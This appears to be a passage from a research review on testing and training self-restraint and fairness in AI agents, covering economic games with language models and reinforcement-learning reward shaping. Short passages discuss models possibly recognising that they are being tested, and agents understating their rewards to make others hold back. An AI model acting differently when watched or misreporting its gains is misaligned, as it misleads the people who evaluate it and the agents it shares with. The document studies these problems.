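In the human experiment in *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?* (2026), each participant divided 100 coins once and watched once while predicting the other participant's gift. Researchers can similarly test a model as both dictator and recipient. If it gives 20 points as a dictator but calls anything below 50 unfair as a recipient, it holds others to a standard it doesn't meet. Each role needs a fresh conversation, since otherwise the model may be repaying an earlier gift.

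Another option is to make the agent choose before it knows its role. Van Leeuwen and Alger had people decide for both roles in this way, and *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) uses their data to predict gifts. An even split chosen this way is weak evidence of restraint, because a selfish agent may want to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. If gifts double in value, a selfish agent with an equal chance of either role should give everything away, since this raises its expected payoff from 50 to 100 points. The test of restraint is therefore how the choice changes when the agent learns that it is the dictator. If its gift drops from 50 to 20, the recipient gets 30 points less because the agent knew about its advantage.

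Raising the stakes makes it more expensive to give away the same share. In a study of 916 people in Indian villages, Andersen and colleagues found that proposers offered a smaller share of larger sums. Polachek and colleagues extended that study, using sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Language models, however, may react to the digits rather than the stakes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that rescaling the payoffs, which leaves a game formally unchanged, systematically affects how often models cooperate. Writing the same sum as $10 and as 1,000 cents is a simple control. Odd sums are also useful. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) allows only whole-dollar gifts from sums of $5 to $15, so a dictator with $5 can't split it equally and has to decide who gets the extra dollar.

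Researchers can also change who receives the payoff. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tells a model that its tokens determine how many extra GPU cores the recipient gets, how strongly someone steers the recipient's later answers toward helpfulness, or how many dollars a person receives. Its tasks are gambles, but the method also suits sharing tasks. If an agent gives away half of its own tokens but very little of its principal's, it treats the two differently. Whether it should depends partly on what principals want, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses both games to compare what people expect of humans and of models that act for them.

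### Threats to validity

**Learned answers.** The dictator and ultimatum games are famous, so a model may repeat a published result without considering the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) checks for this with altered versions of well-known games. One version has a new cover story, another has shifted numbers, and a third has payoffs that make the published result unprofitable. In the third version of the ultimatum game, the responder gets 40 points for refusing. A responder that follows the payoffs therefore refuses an offer of 37, while one that copies the usual human threshold of about a third of the sum accepts it.

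A model playing against itself may never make such an offer, so Bin Tareaf also presented every model with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only one of twelve small open-weight models (which anyone can download) switched from refusing to accepting where the payoffs required. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general check. It fits a statistical model to an agent's choices under some descriptions of a game and tests how well that model predicts the agent's choices under a new description.

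**Wording.** Einwiller and colleagues found that Google's Gemini was far more generous when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Order could also affect other two-option choices, such as those between "Left" and "Right" that *General Social Agents* (2025) takes from Charness and Rabin. Researchers can address these effects by using many wordings, shuffling the options, phrasing half of the prompts as how much to keep and the rest as how much to give, and reporting the spread across wordings along with the average.

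**Misunderstood payoffs.** One of Bin Tareaf's models accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Judged only by its acceptance rate, it might have seemed undemanding. To check whether a model understands the payoffs, researchers can ask it in a separate conversation what each side would receive after a given choice, and they can add choices with an obvious answer, such as 50 points each against 40 each. A model may also just favour certain numbers. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* controls for this by altering a model's internal activity to make it more or less generous, then applying the same alteration to three reasoning puzzles that need a numerical answer but don't involve sharing.

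**Imaginary money.** Many prompts promise payments that a model cannot spend. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tests whether such promises matter by comparing performance on puzzles with and without an offer of money, and with and without an instruction to act like a person. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes a condition without any incentive. These comparisons can show that a promise changes the answers, but if the answers stay the same, the model may be treating the promise as fictional. A stronger check is to give the agent a real budget, such as computing time for a task that researchers will score, and to transfer whatever it gives away. Researchers can then measure how much its score drops because of its generosity.

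**Recognition of the test.** Bin Tareaf asked the models separately whether they could name the experiment from its instructions, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models were small and a model can suspect it is being tested without being able to name the game. A better check is to hide the division task in an ordinary job, such as reserving hours on a shared server, and compare the agent's choices there with its choices in the textbook version.

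**Stated reasons.** In some conversations, Han and colleagues asked each model whether its share of the treasure was acceptable, and in others whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. They also examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models could see everyone's bundles, those asked about acceptability mostly reasoned about fair shares, and those offered a swap reasoned about their own payoff. The reasons depended more on the question than on the allocation, except when the allocation was envy-free. Researchers can test a stated reason by removing what it refers to. If a model writes that it gave 40 points to avoid a refusal, its gift should fall when the recipient cannot refuse.

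Converting written answers into numbers can also introduce errors. Einwiller and colleagues had each model convert its own answers and dropped the refusals, which would distort the average if a model refused more often in some conditions than in others. Albayaydh and Zhao found that faulty detection of agreements had made free-form negotiation look much less successful than it was. After an audit, one model's success rate was about 97%. Reading a sample of the transcripts by hand takes little effort and can catch such errors.

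### Why 1,000 samples are not 1,000 subjects

If researchers put one prompt to one model 1,000 times, they learn precisely how that model answers that prompt, but little about other prompts and nothing about other models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the repeated answers as draws from a single model's distribution, and warns that treating them as separate participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave one described person nothing and another 15 of 30 cents every time, so more runs would have added no information.

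A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly the information shrinks. If *N* answers come in groups of *k*, one group for each wording, and answers within a group have a correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent answers. With ten wordings, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 answers are worth about 20.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one independent unit. Counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends choosing the sample size by the number of independent units. For a claim about language models in general, each model is one unit, and several models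 from the same developer may amount to fewer independent units than there are models.

### A small test plan

The following plan tests one model for self-restraint with 1,600 answers. The agent divides 100 points in four games: an ordinary dictator game, an ultimatum game, a dictator game in which gifts double, and one in which they halve. In the ultimatum game, the responder refuses any offer below a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 30, and the prompt explains this rule. A selfish proposer does best to offer 30, which is always accepted and leaves it 70 points. An offer of 20 would leave it 80 points two times out of three, for an average of about 53.

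Each game has two conditions. In one, the points are imaginary. In the other, they are converted into computing time for a later task, and researchers score the result. Each combination of game and condition uses 20 wordings, ten in the language of economics experiments and ten about colleagues who share a server. The agent answers every wording ten times, each time in a new conversation. Researchers check in separate conversations whether it understands the payoffs.

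The table shows how many points four simple types of agent would give.

| Agent | Dictator | Ultimatum | Gifts double | Gifts halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely selfish | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Guilt weight β = 0.4 | 0 | 30 | 33 | 0 |
| Guilt weight β = 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| Always gives half the points | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The main comparison is between the average dictator gift and the average ultimatum offer when the points can be exchanged for computing time. Researchers average the ten answers to each wording, subtract the gift from the offer, and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the 20 differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, the interval extends about 5.6 points on either side of the mean, which is narrow enough to detect a gap of 15. The other comparisons, between real and imaginary stakes and between the two kinds of wording, are secondary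 and need a correction for multiple tests. Researchers should publish the plan before the first run, as Bin Tareaf did.

A dictator gift with a confidence interval entirely below 5 points, combined with an ultimatum offer of about 30, would count against restraint. The agent would then be sharing only because the other side can refuse. If it still gives when the recipient gets two points for each point given, it has some guilt, but too little to share when the recipient gets only one. It would also count against restraint if the agent made large gifts of imaginary points but stopped once the points could be exchanged for computing time.

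An agent that gives 50 points in all four games may have a habit of halving numbers, or it may be maximizing the product of the payoffs, which also means giving 50 at every price. To tell which, researchers can repeat the ordinary dictator game with a recipient who already owns 100 points. An agent that maximizes the product of final holdings then gives nothing, while one that halves numbers still gives 50.

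## Training reinforcement-learning agents with fairness rewards

The developer of a reinforcement-learning agent can train it to hold back by changing what it is rewarded for. In reward shaping, the developer adds a term to the points the agent earns in its game, and the agent learns to increase the total. If the term penalizes inequality, the agent may learn to pass up points it could easily have taken. Hughes and colleagues built such a term from the Fehr–Schmidt formula in 2018, and much of the later work is on extensions of their method or alternatives to it.

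### From a payoff formula to a training signal

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, but a learning agent collects its rewards one at a time. Suppose agent A eats an apple now and agent B eats one two steps later. A comparison of the rewards at each step would put A ahead by an apple at first and B ahead by an apple later, although both have eaten the same amount. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare the running records mentioned earlier, which change at every step according to the rule

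new record = γλ × old record + new reward.

The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward is worth to the agent for each step of delay, and the developer chooses λ to control how quickly the record fades.

The envy and guilt penalties are then based on the gaps between these records, and an agent's training reward is what it just earned in the game minus both penalties. The table shows the two-apple example, with records that keep 90% of their value at each step. A has only a guilt penalty, with a weight of 0.05, and B has only an envy penalty, with a weight of 5.

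| Step | Apples eaten (A, B) | Records (A, B) | Training reward of A | Training reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.95 | −5 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0 | −0.045 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0.81, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Finally, Hughes and colleagues update the policy with an actor-critic algorithm, which uses a neural network with two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each possible action, and the critic estimates how much training reward will follow. After a few steps, the algorithm adds the training rewards collected so far to the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, then subtracts the critic's initial estimate. If the critic predicted 2 and the sum is 2.7, the actions turned out 0.7 better than expected, and the algorithm makes them more likely in similar situations. A penalty for being ahead lowers the sum, so the actions that led to the penalty become less likely.

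Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. In the dictator game, a player needs a guilt weight above 0.5 to give anything away. A much smaller weight can be enough here because the penalty recurs at every step until the reward has faded from the agent's record. If the record keeps 96% of its value per step, an agent that stays ahead of everyone incurs a total penalty of 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 apples for each apple it eats, ignoring discounting, so it does better to leave the apple.

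Running records of rewards aren't necessary in every game. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) uses only current rewards. In one of its games, players eat mushrooms that immediately affect the other players' rewards, so comparing rewards at each step misses little.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in two video games, which other researchers have since reused many times. Five agents move around a grid in both games, each sees only the area around itself, and every apple is worth one point. An agent can also fine another, which lowers its own score by 1 point and the target's by 50.

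In Cleanup, the apples grow in a field only while waste covers less than 40% of a separate river. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and each game starts with more than that amount, so an agent has to clean before any apples can grow. An agent that cleans is away from the field while the others collect the apples it has made possible. Cleanup is therefore a public goods game in which contributions take time and effort.

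In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, and agents don't have to clean. The chance per step that an apple appears in an empty spot is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none, so a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent does best in the short run by eating as fast as it can, but if they all do this, they all do badly in the long run.

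Agents without fairness rewards failed in both games. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilt-averse agents learned to clean regularly and the group's total reward rose. Envy did not improve cooperation in that game. In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, while guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it.

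The difference comes from what each game requires. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly shrink its lead by cleaning, which creates apples for others to eat. In Harvest, it would have to leave particular apples alone at particular moments, and its lead gives it little information about which ones. The envious agent there fines others when they pull ahead, so it punishes them when and where they overharvest. In Cleanup, a fine punishes a free-rider but doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

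In both cases, the benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delivered the penalties for inequality late. They conclude that inequity aversion (their name for both penalties together) serves as an early warning. A penalty normally arrives immediately, whereas an agent may never connect an empty field with what it did hundreds of steps earlier.

Only guilt produces self-restraint as defined at the start. In Harvest, the envious agent's neighbours eat less because it fines them for eating too much, and restraint to avoid a penalty doesn't count. The group also loses a great deal of reward to these fines.

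Three smaller games by Hughes and colleagues are closer to a dictator game. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and one can press a button. In one game, all the apples were in the button-holder's room, and the button moved the uneaten ones to the other room. Guilt-averse agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, although they could only lose by doing so. In another, the button destroyed a richer neighbour's uneaten apples, and envious agents pressed it although they had nothing to gain. The formula predicts this levelling down when the envy weight is positive and an agent can destroy another's apples without losing any of its own.

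### Training toward a target balance

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced envy and guilt with a penalty for missing a target angle of social value orientation. They calculated the actual angle from the agent's own reward and the average reward of the others. A target of 0 degrees means keeping everything, 45 degrees means equality, and 90 degrees means leaving everything to the others. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. All agents had the same target in some populations, while targets varied around an average in others. The table gives the total reward per group and an equality score (one minus the Gini coefficient).

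| Target angles | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, agents that aimed for equality shared almost perfectly equally but collected little. Groups of pure altruists collected far more but shared it very unequally. Someone has to receive what altruists give up, and in these groups most agents did the useful work while a few specialized in eating. Mixed populations avoided much of this inequality, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the altruists.

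In two mixed populations that did well, the agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, kept farther from others while harvesting, and went to clean the river while apples were still in view. But their rewards were somewhat more selfish than their targets.

### Training on what the other expects

Nguyen and colleagues trained agents with guilt aversion, a penalty for giving the other player less than it expects. Each agent estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate and how likely the other player thinks the agent is to cooperate. From these estimates, it calculates the payoff the other player presumably expects. After each round, the agent updates both estimates and subtracts the guilt penalty from its reward.

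The test was the stag hunt, in which two players can catch a stag only together. In one version, each gets 40 points if both hunt the stag and 20 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that player gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Hunting hares is the safe choice, so selfish learners often settle for it. An agent that feels guilt may choose differently if it believes the other player expects 25 points. When both hunt hares, the other falls 5 points short, and the agent's reward is 20 minus 5 times its guilt sensitivity. With a sensitivity above 4, this is less than the zero it would get by hunting the stag alone, so it hunts the stag even if the other doesn't. If the other expects only 20 points, no sensitivity is high enough, because hunting hares already meets that expectation, so this kind of guilt cannot start cooperation among agents that expect no more than that from each other.

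In a small-grid version of the stag hunt, Nguyen and colleagues started training the agents next to the hares. Selfish agents soon learned to hunt hares. Agents with the Fehr–Schmidt penalties learned to hunt the stag, and guilt-averse agents learned to do so faster, especially if they kept updating their estimate of what the other agent believed. When the agents started training next to the stag, all those with social rewards did about equally well.

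### A controller that alternates between taking and holding back

*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) describes an experiment in which ten pac-men chase ghosts. Each pac-man becomes larger and faster with every ghost it eats, so an early lead tends to grow. Selfish agents ate 791 ghosts in total, but the most successful one ate 202 and the least successful only 1. Agents with Hughes's penalties were hardly more equal, with individual totals ranging from 2 to 152.

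Jiang and Lu instead give each agent the reward

(*ū* / *c*) / (ε + |*u*/*ū* − 1|),

where *u* is the agent's average reward so far, *ū* is the average over all the agents, *c* is the largest reward possible in one step and ε is a small constant, here 0.1. The numerator rises with the group's output, and the denominator rises with the agent's distance from the average in either direction. If *ū* is 0.2 and *c* is 1, an agent exactly at the average gets 2, while an agent at twice the average gets about 0.18.

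A single policy had trouble learning this, because the best action in a given situation depends on how well the agent has done relative to the others. Jiang and Lu therefore train a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy collects as much as it can. The other three get no points from the game and learn to behave in ways the controller can tell apart, which in practice included staying away from the ghosts. The controller learned to choose the greedy sub-policy when its agent was below average and one of the other three when it was above.

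With the controller, every pac-man ate between 79 and 94 ghosts. Restraint by the strongest agents did not reduce the group's total, which rose to 830, evidently because ten agents of similar size cover the field better than one very large agent and nine small ones. Without the controller, the agents were just as equal but ate only 251 ghosts in total. Restraint did reduce total use when four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. Selfish agents used it 96% of the time, with one agent taking nearly all of that time. With the controller, total use fell to 90%, and each agent used the resource between 18% and 28% of the time.

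### Training on the logarithm of each agent's return

Xu and colleagues trained agents on their logarithmic formula, in which *w* is the weight on the others' payoffs. They apply the logarithm to each agent's expected total reward over the game, so temporary gaps in reward do not matter.

To update a policy, the algorithm estimates how much better than expected an action is for each agent, then divides that by the agent's expected total reward. Suppose one agent expects 20 apples and another expects 5. An extra apple then counts 1/20 for the richer agent and 1/5 for the poorer one. If *w* is 0.5, an apple for the poorer agent counts 0.1 in the richer agent's update, while an apple for the richer agent itself counts 0.05.

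In Cleanup with seven agents, a group that maximized the sum of the logarithms ate about 120 apples per game by the end of training. A group that maximized the plain sum of the rewards ate about 40, and only two of its seven agents learned to harvest. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents in the second group receive so much reward for what others do that they can't tell which of their own actions were useful. Dividing by expected totals reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, and the best results came from agents that put somewhat more weight on themselves, with *w* at 0.7.

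These are early results. Apples grew back so quickly that seven agents could hardly create a shortage, and dividing resources fairly is easier when they are plentiful. Xu and colleagues have not proved that the training settles on stable behaviour, and their better-performing algorithm does not fully follow the mathematics they derived.

### Selfish agents exploit guilt-averse ones

Hughes and colleagues call their guilt-averse agents "quite exploitable". In Harvest, a selfish agent can eat the apples that another agent leaves for the good of the group. In Cleanup, guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it.

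A simplified version of their analysis shows why. Suppose that in the short run a free-rider earns 3 points and a cooperator earns 1, and that repeated penalties bring the total guilt weight to 1.25. A free-rider is penalized only for its 2-point lead over cooperators, so its penalty depends on how many of the other agents cooperate. If three of the four others do, it loses 1.25 × 2 × 3/4, or about 1.9 points, and keeps 1.1, which is still more than a cooperator gets. If all four cooperate, it loses 2.5 points and keeps 0.5, so it does better to cooperate too. If a selfish agent replaces one of the four, the remaining agents do better by free-riding, and they stop cooperating. A developer who releases one guilt-averse agent among agents trained by other companies should therefore expect it either to abandon its restraint or to subsidize the other agents.

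Hughes and colleagues tested envy as a remedy, since an envious agent fines those who get ahead. One envious agent is enough in Harvest, but this approach wastes rewards and has no effect in Cleanup. The researchers expect a combination of approaches to be necessary.

*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) takes contributions into account when agents compare rewards. Each agent estimates how different its surroundings would look if another agent had been absent, and expresses this impact as a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the other agent's reward by that number before comparing it with its own. Agents trained this way collected 663 points in Cleanup, compared with 432 for agents with the ordinary guilt penalty. But the method does not protect against free-riders. If a cleaner and a free-rider both have 10 points and the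 free-rider's impact is 0.2, the cleaner treats the free-rider as having only 2 points and gets a guilt penalty for a lead of 8. In recordings of the trained agents, one cleaned while the others stayed in the field and collected apples.

Charness and Rabin's formula, which lowers an agent's concern for a partner who has behaved badly, is more promising. But an agent in Cleanup would first have to learn to recognize bad behaviour from what it can see on the grid.

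### Agents reduce the penalty by earning less

An agent that is ahead can narrow the gap by helping others or by collecting less, and collecting less is often easier to learn. In the one-off Fehr–Schmidt formula, collecting less is never worthwhile because the guilt weight is below 1. With running records, the repeated penalties for collecting a reward can add up to more than the reward, as in the example where taking one apple brings penalties worth 1.25 apples. The agent may then leave an apple uncollected even when nobody else will take it.

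When Jiang and Lu gave four agents Hughes's two penalties, the shared resource stood idle 28% of the time, compared with 4% for selfish agents, and the division was still quite unequal. Guilt seems to have contributed to the idle time, but it may not be the only cause because both penalties were active.

Their own remedy is the numerator of the fair-efficient reward, which falls when the group produces less. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) drop the penalty altogether. Their agents maximize a welfare function that increases with both total reward and equality, using a neural network with a separate part for each aim. They report better results than earlier methods on both aims. An agent also gains nothing by throwing away its own reward under the logarithms that Xu and colleagues use.

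### Weights do not carry over to a new game

Jiang and Lu took the weights of 5 and 0.05 directly from Hughes and colleagues, and warn that the choice may greatly affect performance. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi trained agents with a guilt weight of 0.05 in new versions of the original games, Cleanup and Harvest. These agents earned 11% less than selfish ones in Cleanup (432 points against 484) and 20% less in Harvest (495 against 622). Cleanup used a different learning algorithm, and Harvest had four agents instead of five, so this isn't an exact replication, but it shows that the benefit of guilt depends on details unrelated to fairness.

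Researchers usually search for new weights in each game. McKee and colleagues penalized agents for missing a target angle, and their search gave that penalty a weight of 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. Making all the rewards ten times larger would increase the agent's own reward but leave the angle unchanged, so the same penalty would matter only a tenth as much. Searching is also slow, since a single run by Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi took between 10 and 28 days.

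In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (August 2026), Mehta and Shah proposed measuring the guilt weight in people instead. They used a public dataset in which 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered a participant's happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They used this difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight.

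They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, in which the agents take turns choosing for both. If the chooser picks the lottery and the partner gets less than the lottery's average payout, the chooser's reward is reduced by the weight times the shortfall. Three other pairs had weights that did not come from the data.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
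| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 45.9% | 18.4 |
| People | 48.4% | – |

The agents with the human weight behaved most like people, but their total was lower, at 18.4 instead of 22.7. Mehta and Shah do not specify whether the total includes the guilt penalties. If it does, part of the drop comes from the penalties, not from lost income.

The match is weak evidence. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16. That range includes all the other weights in the table, as well as negative weights, which would reward the chooser for the partner's bad luck. The one-sided p-value is 0.44, so a difference at least this large would occur 44% of the time if there were no guilt effect. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate isn't statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption.

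They also trained each condition only once, with one random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run). The 1,000 games played afterwards show precisely how one trained pair behaves, but not whether another run with the same weight would produce a pair that behaves the same way. The six-point difference between the weights of 1 and 1.118 could easily be due to chance in training.

Even a precise estimate of the weight would have a units problem, because the weight comes from happiness points but Mehta and Shah apply it to payoffs. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would presumably have behaved almost selfishly. Measuring human guilt may still be a good way to set the weight, but it would take far more data, many training runs and a way to convert feelings into payoffs.

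### Agents need to know what the others earn

All of these methods rely on information that an agent outside a laboratory may not have. A company's negotiating agent, for example, would rarely know what the other side earns. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see everyone's running record. Nguyen and colleagues' agents learn after each round whether the other agent was cooperating, and Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi's need to know every agent's actions.

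Jiang and Lu's remedy is the most practical because their agents need to know only the group's average reward, which they can estimate by gossip. Each agent starts with its own average reward as its estimate and repeatedly moves it toward the estimates of the agents it can see. The pac-men did as well with gossip as with the true average, eating 841 ghosts in total and between 76 and 95 each.

Gossip works only if the agents report honestly. An agent that understates its rewards lowers everyone's estimate of the average, so the others appear further ahead than they are and hold back more. The agent with the highest rewards would gain the most from understating them.

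## How language models divide money

A language model's sharing habits come from human text and post-training. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, it has no guilt weight that its developer chose and can look up in the code, so researchers can only discover these habits by giving the model something to divide.

### When nobody can object

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models in dictator games: Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the standard condition, the model had $10 to divide and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The researchers then changed one thing at a time, trying eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, including litres of water and kilograms of rice.

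The researchers plot the answers but don't report averages. For most models, the plots centre on an even split regardless of the prompt, amount or unit, and most departures from that split are towards giving more. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* reports an average for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 46.4% under a neutral prompt. Humans playing the dictator in the dictator game give about 28%.

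The prompt's wording affects these results more for some models than for others. Short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. The long prompt that xAI wrote for Grok made Gemini, GPT and Llama much more generous. Gemini also gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a smaller share. Claude's and DeepSeek's results hardly changed in any condition. One can reasonably say that those two split evenly, but a single figure for Gemini would mostly reflect the prompt used.

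### When the other side can refuse

Polachek and colleagues ran both games on ten models, with instructions from an ultimatum experiment in Indian villages. The economists who ran that experiment wanted to see low offers, so they wrote in the instructions that a proposer who offered the minimum could earn the most money. The villagers offered 19% on average, less than half of what proposers usually offer. A model that offers 30% is more generous than these villagers, but less generous than people in general. Polachek and colleagues also began the prompts for both games by asking the model to respond as if it were human.

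The table gives the average share each model gave away, calculated from the published means for five stakes between 20 and 200,000 rupees.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
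| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

Two of the model names are doubtful. The paper's text uses the names GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for those models.

Only the first five models in the table offered more when the recipient could refuse. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 offered more than the villagers at every stake the two experiments shared, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less. The other four models offered more than the villagers at some stakes and less at others.

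The villagers offered 24% of 20 rupees but only 12% of 20,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell steadily as the stakes rose, from 6% to zero. The other models' offers rose and fell with no obvious pattern. In the dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20 rupees, half of 200, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000, and all 300 of its answers at each of these stakes were identical. Neither selfishness nor generosity easily explains why it gave a smaller share at 2,000 rupees than at 200 or 200,000. At 2,000 rupees, Sonnet also offered twice as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, although its average puts it among the models that supposedly can't distinguish between the two games.

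Surprisingly, some models gave away less when the recipient could refuse. GPT-4 gave away 49% in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, and 22% in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues infer that such models fail to distinguish the games, but the difference may instead come from the instructions. The ultimatum version contains an extra passage arguing that a responder who wants money will accept any positive offer. A model that believes this would not expect a refusal and would have an added reason to offer little. GPT-4 may therefore have understood both games and offered less in the ultimatum game because the passage persuaded it. Researchers could check this by rerunning the ultimatum game without the passage.

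Two variations by Polachek and colleagues also show how easily these offers change. In one, the prompt states that the proposer already owns 493 rupees. This lowered the ultimatum offers of nine of the ten models, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, while the villagers' earlier earnings did not significantly affect their offers. Guilt would be expected to make a proposer that counts its savings offer more.

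In the other variation, the researchers repeated the request to respond as if human near the end of the ultimatum prompt. The repetition alone raised offers by about 30 points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's offers to 30% every time.

### Offers of more than half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran the ultimatum game with simpler prompts that don't recommend an offer. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the responder was a person or another AI model, and whether the proposing model played for itself or advised a person who would receive the money. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as a responder.

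| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. In the first, the model plays much like a profit maximizer, making tiny offers and accepting almost anything. In the second, it plays like a person, offering near half and refusing low offers. In the third, which the researchers call altruistic, it offers considerably more than half, which people rarely do.

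The same model can show all three patterns, so they describe individual answers better than they describe models. The researchers estimate that Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person. Its overall average of 44% resembles a typical human offer largely because its very high and very low offers cancel out.

Most of the models made different offers to people than to other AIs. The distilled DeepSeek model (a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1) offered people about half at every stake. When it played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from about half of $10 to about 6% of $10,000, and when it advised a person playing against an AI, it offered about 10% at every stake. GPT-5 mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B also offered people more, by 7 to 13 points on average, while Gemma offered them 24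 points less. A proposer would offer people more if it expected people to refuse unfair offers and machines to accept them, or if it cared more about people.

The models also had to write down their reasons. The most common theme in the explanations for very generous offers was the risk of refusal, and fairness mostly came up as a way to reduce that risk. Mistral, for example, advised a person to give an AI responder $9 out of $10 to maximize the chance of acceptance. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models treat generosity as the safest way to avoid ending up with nothing, but warn that a written reason doesn't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

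The risk of refusal cannot justify these offers for a proposer that wants money. Mistral's advice leaves the proposer $1. An even split would leave $5, so offering $9 is better only if more than 80% of responders would refuse half. Even at 68%, the average offer of Llama 3.2 3B, more than a third of responders would have to refuse an even split. Mistral's own demand as a responder was only 47%. Either the models badly overestimate the risk, or they try to secure acceptance without considering how much money they give up, or their stated reason has little to do with their offers. Araujo and Uhlig did not run a dictator game, which would have shown whether the models are still generous when nobody can refuse.

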